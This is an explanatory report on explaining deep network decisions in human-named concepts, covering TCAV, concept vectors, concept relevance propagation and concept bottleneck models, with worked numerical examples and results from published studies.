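# Explaining deep model decisions in human-named concepts

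## What does it mean to explain a decision in named concepts?

Concept-based explanation methods describe a deep neural network's decision in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can recognise and usually name. They belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine learning systems understandable to people. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph "zebra", the explanation might be that the picture scored high on "striped" and "four-legged", and that "striped" contributed most to the label.

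A deep network's decision has to be restated in named concepts because the network itself contains no such names. MYCIN, a medical program of the early 1970s, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis, but a deep network has no hand-written rules. Training adjusts its numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples, without naming any of the quantities computed in between. Yet people want reasons for what such systems decide. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points to medical diagnoses, loan applications and recommended jail sentences as examples of decisions that create this demand.

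### A network small enough to follow

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The numbers a layer produces for an input are its activations. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixels. For each class, the final layer often multiplies every activation from the previous layer by a fixed weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, call the result the logit of the class. The logit of class *k* is *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ, where *h* is the list of activations, *w*ₖ is the list of weights and *b*ₖ is the constant. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit.

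Suppose the layer before the last has only three activations, and a photograph of a zebra on grass produces the list (3, 1, 2). The final layer has weights (2, 0, 1) and constant −1 for "zebra", and weights (0, 1, 2) and constant 0 for "horse":

- zebra: 2×3 + 0×1 + 1×2 − 1 = 7
- horse: 0×3 + 1×1 + 2×2 + 0 = 5

The answer is "zebra". This arithmetic fully describes the last step, but a reader can't interpret it without knowing what the 3, the 1 and the 2 stand for. Suppose the first activation rises with stripes, the second with grass and the third with a four-legged shape. Then stripes contributed 6 points to "zebra", legs contributed 2, and grass contributed none.

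Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, and a nameable property is often spread over many of them. Researchers therefore often represent a concept by a direction in activation space, called a concept vector, rather than by a single activation.

Face recognition networks work in the same way up to the last step. The network turns each photograph into one vector, the face template, and the system then compares templates with each other instead of scoring classes. In *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025) a template has 512 numbers. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which for templates *a* and *b* is

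cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means the photographs are more likely to show the same person. Deciding whether they do is called face verification. The system compares the score with a threshold and declares a match or a non-match, as *ScoreShield* (2026) describes. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, the best systems reject fewer than 1% of genuine pairs at a setting that accepts only 0.01% of impostor pairs.

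Once the system has scaled both templates to length one, the formula reduces to a sum of products, *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ and so on. The numbers in the second photograph's template then act as weights on those in the first, like the fixed weights for "zebra", and they have no names either. Training shapes a template to tell people apart, but Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) stress in *SCOUT* that it also carries a good deal of information about how a face looks. The presence of a particular piece of that information doesn't show that it affects a match.

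### Where and what

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap. An algorithm estimates how much each pixel contributed to the output and overlays the estimates on the picture as colours. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) still ranks heatmaps as the most prevalent way of showing which regions matter. But a region can matter for many reasons, and a heatmap doesn't show which one applies. *CRAFT* (2022), which introduced a method for extracting concepts, describes this as the difference between "where" a model looks and "what" it sees there.

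Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, gave three portraits to a network that estimates age groups. The heatmaps highlighted the eye region in all three but didn't show which features the network had used there. A concept-level analysis found different features for each age group: large irides and round eyes for 3–7; more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows for 25–32; and heavy wrinkles, pronounced tear sacs and a large knobby nose for 60 and over.

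The same researchers tested whether the extra information helps. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image, and asked people to judge from an explanation whether the border had affected a prediction. People who saw the concept-based explanation answered correctly in 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of the cases where it had not. With Integrated Gradients, a heatmap method, the figures were 53.7% and 49.7%, close to chance, yet those participants were the most confident, at about 77%. Grad-CAM, another heatmap method, did better at 74.9% and 52.6%, so heatmaps can help, at least when the question is about something in a known location.

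Yeh and colleagues recount an older experiment with a similar result. Fifty people judged whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed beneath it. Using heatmaps, 52% answered correctly, but they almost always did so when using concept scores. Yeh and colleagues suggest that human-defined concepts made the difference, though this required somebody to think of the caption as a concept beforehand.

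### Vocabulary, measurement and rule

Every concept explanation consists of a vocabulary (the list of concepts it may use), a way of measuring each concept on an input, and a rule that combines the measurements into the model's output.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define the first two parts exactly. A concept is a function that assigns every possible input a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for matters of degree. An extractor estimates that value from the activations. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call the map from activations to concept scores the concept projection. They also assign each concept an importance and call the rule that recomputes the output from the explanation a surrogate. In the zebra network, the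 vocabulary is "striped", "grassy" and "four-legged", the projection returns the three activations without confining them to the range 0 to 1, and the surrogate is the weighted sum.

Any one of the parts can be wrong while the other two are in order.

**The named concepts may leave out one that the model uses.** How much this damages the explanation depends on the model. Yeh and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the input is a row of independent coin flips and the model outputs 1 if the number of heads is odd. An explanation that includes every coin accounts for the output perfectly, but if it omits even one, the remaining coins predict the output no better than chance, however many there are. Few image classifiers can be this brittle, but the example shows that nine concepts out of ten don't necessarily give nine tenths of the explanation.

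**The measurement can track the wrong thing.** In another of their examples, a model sorts animals purely by colour. Cats and dogs are equally common in the data, but nine in ten cats are white and nine in ten dogs are black. A concept vector for "cat" learned from these pictures may lie close to the one for colour. The analysis will then give "cat" a high importance score that largely reflects colour.

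**An explanation's rule can differ from the model's.** In the zebra network, the true weights are 2 for "striped" and 1 for "four-legged". An explanation that gives them weights of 1 and 2.5 would still produce the right logit for the zebra photograph, 3 + 5 − 1 = 7, but it attributes most of it to "four-legged". For a plain brown horse with activations (0, 1, 2), the network gives a zebra logit of 1 and the explanation gives 4, so agreement on a single input is weak evidence that the rule is right.

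### Two photographs

The rest of this report uses an example from face verification with invented figures. A system compares photographs A and B, finds a similarity of 0.62 and declares a match because its threshold is 0.40. An explanation lists three concepts and starts from a baseline of 0.10.

| Concept | Photo A | Photo B | Contribution to similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrow thickness | thick | thick | +0.30 |
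| Hair type | curly | curly | +0.20 |
| Glasses | yes | no | −0.05 |

The surrogate is a sum that comes to 0.55. This is on the correct side of the threshold and 0.07 below the system's score.

The gap may come from a missing concept, such as the shape of the nose. It may also understate what is missing, because two omitted features can have opposite effects that cancel. The score for eyebrow thickness may partly respond to the dark frame of the glasses in photo A, which would make it a bad measurement even though both people do have thick eyebrows. The rule may also be wrong. If the same person is photographed without the glasses and the similarity changes by 0.20, the −0.05 in the table was incorrect. Readers can't detect any of these faults from the table alone.

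### Explaining a finished model, or building one that explains itself

The table describes a system that has already been trained. Researchers call such explanations post-hoc because the concepts describe the decision but had no part in making it. The alternative is to build the model so that it must decide through concepts. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts the concept values and then computes its decision from them alone. The combining rule is then part of the model, so no surrogate has to approximate it. The other two parts remain open to doubt, because a unit labelled "glasses" may still respond to something other than glasses.

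Researchers disagree about whether building models this way reduces accuracy. Kumar and Ahuja write that inherently interpretable models often do worse than black-box ones. Phillips and colleagues report that other researchers share this view, but that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes it. She argues that the trade-off is not necessary and that in many cases an interpretable model loses no accuracy.

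Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) defines a global explanation as one that identifies trends in the model's behaviour as a whole. In a local example from *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a network classified a picture of an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. A global explanation would measure how much "spotted" contributes to "dalmatian" over many pictures.

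Heatmaps are local, meaning each one explains a single input. Concept explanations mix local and global scope. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) points out that the link between a word and the activations holds for every input. The concept's contribution, however, changes from one picture to the next. The two scopes are easy to confuse. Even if a face network is sensitive to eyebrows in general, eyebrows may not have decided the match between two particular faces.

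### Interpretability and faithfulness

An explanation is interpretable to the extent that people can understand it, and faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes. Phillips and colleagues treat these as two separate principles, which they call "Meaningful" and "Explanation Accuracy". They also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer is right. The distinction matters because an explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong, as "spotted" can be in the ox example. Explanations of this kind are the most useful to anyone trying to repair the network.

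Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation completely faithful if the surrogate, given only the explanation, reproduces the model's output on every input. Otherwise, they measure unfaithfulness as the distance between the two outputs, summed over the inputs. This measure misses mislabeled concepts. If the labels "striped" and "grassy" were swapped in the zebra network, the explanation would be false, but the surrogate would still reproduce every output because none of the numbers would change. Faithfulness therefore also has to require that each concept score track the property it is named after.

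Faithfulness and ease of understanding conflict because people need short explanations and networks compute a great deal. Printing all 512 numbers of both templates, with their products, would be a perfectly faithful explanation of the match between A and B, but it would help nobody. Three facial features are easy to grasp, but they discard most of what the system computed. Kumar and Ahuja ask for the simplest surrogate possible, because the surrogate stands for the reasoning a reader must do to get from the explanation to the decision. They object to showing people a short list of concepts while an elaborate surrogate recovers the output, since this moves the difficulty into the surrogate, where nobody measures it. They also find that many visually compelling explanations are not faithful.

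Confusing the two can have practical consequences in face recognition. Phillips and colleagues describe a human examiner who receives advice from an algorithm on which parts of a face are useful. Accurate advice can improve the comparison, but inaccurate advice can lead to a wrong decision. People's own accounts are a poor check on the advice, because studies cited by Phillips and colleagues show that people are inaccurate about which facial features they use to identify someone.

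Fluent language makes the confusion easier. Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026), in *VerLM*, trained a model to compare two photographs and give its reasons in sentences about eyebrow thickness, hair and facial hair. Its training texts came from a language model that described each face separately, then merged the descriptions into an explanation after being told whether the faces matched. Human annotators checked these texts, and the evaluation scores the trained model by how closely its wording resembles them. A high score therefore shows that the model writes the expected kind of explanation, but not that the eyebrows affected its decision. One of the published training texts, for a matching pair of photographs of a woman, includes the claim that "the minor difference lies in the level of detail regarding facial hair", which describes a difference between the two captions rather than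 the faces.

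## How are concepts chosen by people found inside a trained network?

A designed concept is one that people choose and define before looking inside a network. Someone who suspects that an image classifier relies on stripes can easily gather striped pictures, but it is harder to find which activations, if any, respond to the stripes.

### Single units

The simplest approach is to look for a concept in a single unit. In a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, each unit computes the same quantity at every position in the picture, so its activations form a coarse map. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared these maps with pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. The score for a unit and a concept is the area where the unit is strongly active and the concept is marked, divided by the area where at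 least one of these is true. If a unit is strongly active over 40 squares of a grid, a zebra's coat covers 50, and 30 squares belong to both, the score is 30/60 = 0.5. The method names a unit after a concept if their score is high enough.

Naming units after concepts would mean little if any mixture of units matched the concepts equally well. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) compared individual units with random mixtures that carry the same information, and found that the individual units matched human concepts better. But the method needs images with labeled regions, and it can miss a concept that the network spreads over many units.

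### From examples to a score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues avoided both restrictions in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), looks for a direction in one layer's activation space and needs only whole pictures as examples.

1. The analyst collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and counterexamples, usually random photographs.
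2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations *a* at the chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. It has weights *v* and a constant *b*, and it labels a picture "striped" if *v* · *a* + *b* > 0.
4. The weights, scaled to length one, are the concept vector. Geometrically, *v* is the normal of the boundary between the sets, which means that it stands at right angles to the boundary. It points to the striped side.
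5. For each picture *x* of a class, say zebras, the analyst computes how fast the class score *h* changes when the activations move along *v*:
 *S*(*x*) = lim (ε→0) [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*.
 The gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how fast the class score rises with each activation.
6. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this number is positive:
 TCAV = (number of class pictures with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of class pictures).

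Suppose that a layer has two activations, that the vector for "striped" is *v* = (0.8, 0.6), and that three zebra pictures have these gradients:

- (1, −0.5): 0.8×1 − 0.6×0.5 = 0.5
- (−0.2, 0.1): −0.8×0.2 + 0.6×0.1 = −0.1
- (0.5, 0.5): 0.8×0.5 + 0.6×0.5 = 0.7

A small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for the first and third pictures and lower it for the second, so the TCAV score is 2/3.

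*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier and the gradient measure different things. If the classifier separates new pictures well, the layer contains information about stripes. Only the gradient gives evidence about whether the class score depends on that information.

The number *h* can be something other than a class score. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) applied TCAV to CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, with *h* as the similarity between a zebra photograph and the phrase "a photo of a zebra".

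### Why random vectors are needed

Training a linear classifier produces a vector even when both sets of pictures are random, and that vector also has a TCAV score. In the example above, the arbitrary direction (0.6, 0.8) gives products of 0.2, −0.04 and 0.7, so it also scores 2/3. The problem is worse in the zebra network with three activations. Its last step is a weighted sum, so the gradient of the zebra logit is (2, 0, 1) for every picture. Every direction in that layer, including meaningless ones, therefore scores exactly 0 or 1.

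Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random counterexamples. They then use a t-test to check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5, the value for no consistent influence. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a 2010s image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test eliminated it. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores with those of vectors learned from random pictures. This baseline can be used even when the scores for random directions don't average 0.5.

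Both tests detect noise, but they miss a mistake that all the runs share. If every "striped" example happens to show an animal, all 500 vectors will partly represent animals, and the concept can still pass both tests.

### The first experiments

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a setting where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. Each network was trained at a different noise level, which is the fraction of captions replaced by random words. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that depends on captions should do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose with the noise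 level.

Yeh and colleagues recount this caption experiment as one in which people judged the networks from both heatmaps and TCAV scores. But Kim and colleagues describe testing only the heatmaps with people, and they compared the TCAV scores with the known answer themselves. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the scores were right than that they help readers.

A few examples are sometimes enough to find a concept. Using 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, TCAV ranked "arms" as more important to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. This agreed with earlier work in which a picture generated to represent a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

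In a medical test, a model graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A kind of aneurysm typical of grade 2 scored high for grade 1, and the model often rated grade 1 eyes as grade 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight for grade 1.

### The choice of counterexamples and layer

A concept vector points from the counterexamples to the examples, so it can capture anything that distinguishes the two sets. Kim and colleagues use this in relative concept vectors. If the counterexamples for "striped" are dotted and meshed textures, the vector has to capture the kind of pattern rather than whether there is a pattern. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing heatmaps of concepts, also uses other concepts as counterexamples.

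The choice of counterexamples can also make a vector represent the wrong concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for clinical signs in a skin cancer classifier. With random images as counterexamples, the linear classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%. But the vector for regular vascular structures then had a positive cosine similarity (0.11) with only one other concept, its opposite, irregular vascular structures. The researchers suspect that the shared counterexamples caused this. Both vectors may largely have represented vascular structures of any kind.

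They concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores. Yet many of the scores had looked convincing because they agreed across layers and, as a doctor would expect, irregular signs scored high for malignant lesions. Plausible scores are therefore weak evidence that the vectors are right.

The remedy is to inspect the vectors. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether the vectors for related concepts are similar in the ways one would expect. Kim and colleagues sort pictures by their similarity to a vector. When they sorted striped pictures by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because the CEO examples showed suits and ties. The choice of positive examples also matters. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which vectors for the same concept, learned from different picture collections, had little in common.

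The analyst must also choose a layer, and the results can differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues looked for "striped" in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and the linear classifiers exceeded 96% accuracy in every layer tested. The TCAV scores in a late layer indicated that stripes count towards "tiger" and "leopard", but the scores in earlier layers showed no such sensitivity. In a network trained on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, "cross" appeared to count towards a class in one layer and against it in another.

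One measure of agreement between layers is |2(*p* − 0.5)|, where *p* is the share of layers in which a concept scores above the random baseline. It equals 1 if all layers fall on the same side of the baseline and 0 if they split evenly. Over 16 concepts and six classes in ResNet-50, the mean was 0.868, but 14% of the values were 0.5 or lower. Layers usually agree, but it is risky to draw a conclusion from a single layer.

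Two layers can give different results for the same concept without either being wrong. Nicolson and colleagues prove that vectors in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is a linear map plus a function that repeats along the earlier layer's vector. Trained networks are unlikely to meet this condition. The researchers speculate that the vectors capture different components of the same concept, and they advise testing several layers.

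The same problem appears in transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracks concept directions through the layers in which they form. The average cosine between the first and last direction in that range is 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. The method uses the last direction, which has settled by then.

### When the classifier's normal points the wrong way

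Good examples don't guarantee a good vector, because a classifier's weights serve to separate two sets, not to describe what the concept changes. Suppose one activation is the concept plus background noise, and a second is the noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the concept exactly, so an ideal classifier has weights proportional to (1, −1). But adding the concept to a picture changes only the first activation, so the concept's true direction is (1, 0). If the gradient of the class score is (1, 2), its dot product with the true direction is 1, but its dot product with the classifier's weights is 1 − 2 = −1. The TCAV score then counts the picture as one where the concept lowers the class score, when the concept actually raises it.

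Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, describe this problem and propose what they call pattern-based vectors. For a concept that is either present or absent, the calculation is simple:

*v* = (average activations of the examples) − (average activations of the counterexamples).

In the example above, the noise averages out and leaves (1, 0). The researchers tested the idea with pairs of pictures, one with a concept and one without, which gave them the true direction for each pair. Pattern-based vectors matched that direction better than the classifiers' vectors did in every layer, although the classifiers' vectors separated the pictures better.

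Pahde and colleagues also trained three networks on synthetic birds whose classes each depended on a single body part, so the TCAV score for that part should lie far from 0.5. Pattern-based vectors gave the greatest possible distance from 0.5 for all three networks, whereas the classifiers' vectors did so for only one. They still recommend the classifiers' vectors for deciding whether a concept is present in a picture, where separation matters most.

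The average also takes less computing, and Wenkmann and Garreau found that it gave the most stable vectors for a given amount. Classifiers are especially unreliable when examples are scarce. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that with 216 examples and 768 activations, the classifier can learn the reverse of the intended direction. The remedy is to compress the activations to 64 numbers first and to flip the vector if its accuracy on validation examples falls below 50%.

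### Concepts that share a direction

Averaging removes background noise only if the noise is unrelated to the concept. If most pictures of airplanes also show sky, the average for "airplane" will contain sky, and adding more pictures of the same kind won't remove it.

Nicolson and colleagues studied the consequences with their coloured shapes. In one version of the data, every red shape was a triangle, though triangles also came in other colours. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour isn't part of that class's definition. They think it unlikely that the network used colour, because it classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly. But since every red shape was a triangle, a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and never make a mistake. The TCAV score can't settle whether the network used colour, but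 testing the network on pictures of striped red squares would help.

Concepts that exclude each other also affect one another's vectors. Each shape in these pictures has only one colour, so the vector for "red" also came to mean "not blue" and "not green".

Recent methods are meant to separate the directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) penalises overlap between the vectors as they are learned, so that people can add or remove one concept without affecting others that usually accompany it. *ConceptBasis* (2026) fits all the concept labels in one regression, so the vector for "airplane" covers what airplanes add beyond the sky. This requires some pictures that show one without the other. In another version of the coloured shapes, red and triangle always occurred together, and their vectors nearly coincided, because regression on such data cannot determine which of the two a network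 responds to.

Overlap can also reflect a real similarity between concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) derives vectors for 1,036 concepts in language models from short stories. In one model, the vectors for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943, so they might be two estimates of the same direction. To estimate the noise, the researchers split each concept's stories in half and computed a vector from each half. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. Warmth and empathy are therefore distinct directions, but moving along one still means moving almost as far along the other.

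### Sign, size and stability

TCAV counts products of 0.7 and 0.001 equally, as positive. The score is therefore unstable for concepts with little influence, because a slightly different vector can turn 0.001 into −0.001. Wenkmann and Garreau show that using ten times as many random examples cuts the variance of a concept vector to a tenth, but that the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling. An analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores.

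Schnoor and colleagues prefer to put all the examples into one vector and replace the hard vote with a gradual one:

score = average over the class pictures of Φ(*S*(*x*) / τ(*x*)).

Here τ(*x*) is the standard deviation of *S*(*x*) across random choices of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. Suppose three pictures have products of 0.5, −0.01 and 0.7, and τ is 0.2 for each. If a new sample of examples changes −0.01 to 0.01, the ordinary score rises from 0.67 to 1, while the gradual score rises only from 0.82 to 0.84.

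A less steep version of the formula has the same expected value as the average over several runs and, according to the analysis, roughly a third less variance. Tests with ten attributes and ten bird species confirmed the lower variance. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the older score is adequate for ranking concepts that differ clearly.

In the bird tests, some attributes were more common in certain species, so the vector for an attribute partly reflected the species. When compared with a reference that corrected for this, some gradual scores had slightly more error as examples were added, because the vectors became more precise estimates of a direction that was partly wrong.

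The gradual score estimates the probability that a concept's influence is positive, so it still doesn't measure how large the influence is. With enough examples, even a tiny positive influence scores close to 1. Averaging the products *S*(*x*) wouldn't show how much a concept contributed either, because sensitivity describes the effect of adding more of the concept, while a contribution also depends on how much of it is there. For the plain brown horse with activations (0, 1, 2), the zebra network's sensitivity to "striped" is 2, although stripes contributed nothing to its logit. Yeh and colleagues describe a variant of TCAV that accounts for both the sensitivity and the amount of the concept. It starts from the activations with the concept removed, moves them back to their actual values, and multiplies the sensitivity accumulated on the way by the change in the concept.

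### Following the contribution backwards

Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced, also measures how much a concept contributes to a single decision. It builds on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, a heatmap method that passes the class score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each unit receives a share of the score that reflects its contribution to the layer above. In the zebra network, 6 points would flow back through "striped" and 2 through "four-legged", and an ordinary heatmap would mix them. Concept Relevance Propagation blocks all units in a layer except the chosen one. Choosing "striped" produces a heatmap for that concept alone, and the sum of its values is the contribution of stripes.

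For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, with its black eye and red stripe. The concept-level analysis found units for a red spot and black eyes there, and units for dots on the body. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature for this prediction. The method can also trace a unit to those below it. In another network, a unit for "animal on branch" relied on units for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

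The analyst doesn't define these concepts in advance. To show what a unit stands for, Achtibat and colleagues select pictures in which it was most relevant to a prediction, rather than those that activate it most strongly, because a strong activation may not affect the output. People then name the unit after looking at these pictures. The researchers call their own names for the woodpecker's features subjective. Someone who starts with the word "striped" must still find a unit that fits it.

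## How does a model that must decide through named concepts work?

The methods in the last section analyse a network after training. The network wasn't trained to represent particular concepts, such as stripes, so an analyst may not find them in it. A concept bottleneck model learns named concepts during training and has to compute its decision from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form, but the idea is older. The paper cites systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals through named attributes. Ordinary deep networks later became more accurate than these systems.

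The model consists of two functions. A concept predictor *g* turns the input *x* into a list of concept scores, and an output predictor *f* turns those scores into the decision *ŷ*:

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

A developer builds such a model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, then training each unit to match the labels for its concept. Every training example therefore needs concept labels as well as the right answer, but the finished model needs only the input.

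### A decision worked by hand

One of Koh and colleagues' applications is grading knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. Suppose a small version has three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and *f* is their weighted sum plus a constant of 0.2. The figures are invented.

| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow joint space | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
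| Bone spur | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Calcification | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Adding the constant gives a severity of 2.35. A radiologist sees from the X-ray that the supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image. She sets its score to 0, *f* recomputes the sum, and the severity falls to 1.45. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention.

The 0.90 for the bone spur is a term in the sum that produced the grade, whereas the −0.05 for glasses in the face verification example was a surrogate model's estimate.

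An intervention changes the model's score for a concept without changing the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Removing the swelling wouldn't cure the patient, but correcting a wrong score for swelling can still make the model's grade more accurate.

### Three ways to train it

In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels while *g* separately learns to predict them, and the two meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

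Σᵢ [ *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ) + λ Σⱼ *L*_C(*g*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ), *c*ᵢⱼ) ].

Here *y*ᵢ is the right answer for example *i*, *c*ᵢⱼ is its label for concept *j*, and the two *L* terms measure the errors in the answer and in the concepts. λ sets the weight of the concept errors. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network, and a very large λ has the same effect as sequential training.

Koh and colleagues compared the three on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts, and on the CUB dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. The knee grades run from 0 to 3, and the error is the root mean square error. These results are from 2020 and come from the image networks of the time.

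| Training | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it reduced accuracy on the bird task by at least 2.4 points. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to grade knees, so that list was unusually complete. These results support Rudin's view that interpretable models need not be less accurate, but only for tasks that people already solve using a known list of concepts.

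The bird models got about 3% of the concept values wrong, whereas linear classifiers trained on an ordinary network's activations got 9% wrong. But Koh and colleagues set each label by majority vote within a species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled black-winged. A model that recognises a crow by any cue can therefore predict that label correctly without using the wings.

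### Correcting concepts in practice

To simulate a doctor's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept values with the labels. Correcting two concepts cut the error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training did slightly worse than the others without corrections, but it gave the best results with all ten concepts corrected, because its *f* had learned from true values. In one joint model with a λ of only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error, because the model's scores had drifted away from the concepts and *f* had learned from those altered scores.

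Corrections were also awkward on the bird data, where *f* received each concept's logit rather than its probability. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues entered the 95th percentile of the logits seen in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they fed probabilities to *f* instead, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

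In these models, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even those that usually occur with it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) lets one correction update the other concepts by inferring a hidden type of appearance. Suppose half the people in a collection are dressed up. Dressed-up people have a 0.75 chance of wearing earrings and, independently, a 0.75 chance of wearing a necklace. For everyone else, both chances are 0.25. The chance of a necklace is initially 0.5. Once a user confirms the earrings, the chance that the person is dressed up rises to 0.75, and the chance of a necklace rises to 0.75×0.75 + 0.25×0.25 = 0.625. On all four datasets that Park tested, corrections helped this model more than the others in the comparison.

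### Building a bottleneck without labelling every image

Few datasets have concept labels for every image. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) avoids the need for them by starting with a trained network and freezing its weights.

1. They learn a concept vector *v* for each concept from a separate labelled collection, with 50 pairs of images per concept.
2. For each image of the actual task, they record the frozen network's activations *a* and compute the concept score (*a* · *v*) / |*v*|². With activations (1, 2) and the vector (0.8, 0.6) for "striped", which has length one, the score is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.
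3. They train a new linear classifier on these scores, with most of its weights at zero so that people can read it.

If the frozen network is CLIP's image encoder, the user doesn't need example images, because CLIP can turn the word "stripes" into a vector in the same space as its image vectors.

The loss of accuracy depends on the list of concepts. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 labelled concepts, and to 60.0% with concepts from CLIP. The skin-lesion tests used AUC, the chance that the model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one. With only eight concepts, AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.947 on one collection of lesions and from 0.821 to 0.736 on another. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe both skin-lesion results as matching the original model, which overstates the second.

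They also offer a hybrid that adds a direct path from the activations to the output. With the labelled concepts, the hybrid raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 68.0%, but the named concepts then account for only part of each decision.

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also automated the choice of concepts. They asked the language model GPT-3 for each class's most important features, its superclasses and the things commonly seen around it. Then they deleted near-duplicates and any phrase too close to a class name, since the concept "zebra" would not help explain the class "zebra". They used CLIP to score how well each remaining phrase fits each training image. They then trained a projection from the frozen network's activations to reproduce the pattern of those scores, and dropped any concept it reproduced poorly. The last step is again a linear classifier,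 with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

On ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, this model used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy, against 76.1% for the original network. A network with an equally sparse final layer but no concepts reached 74.4%, so sparsity accounts for 1.7 of the 4.1 points lost. The concept scores can be no more accurate than CLIP's matching of images to concepts.

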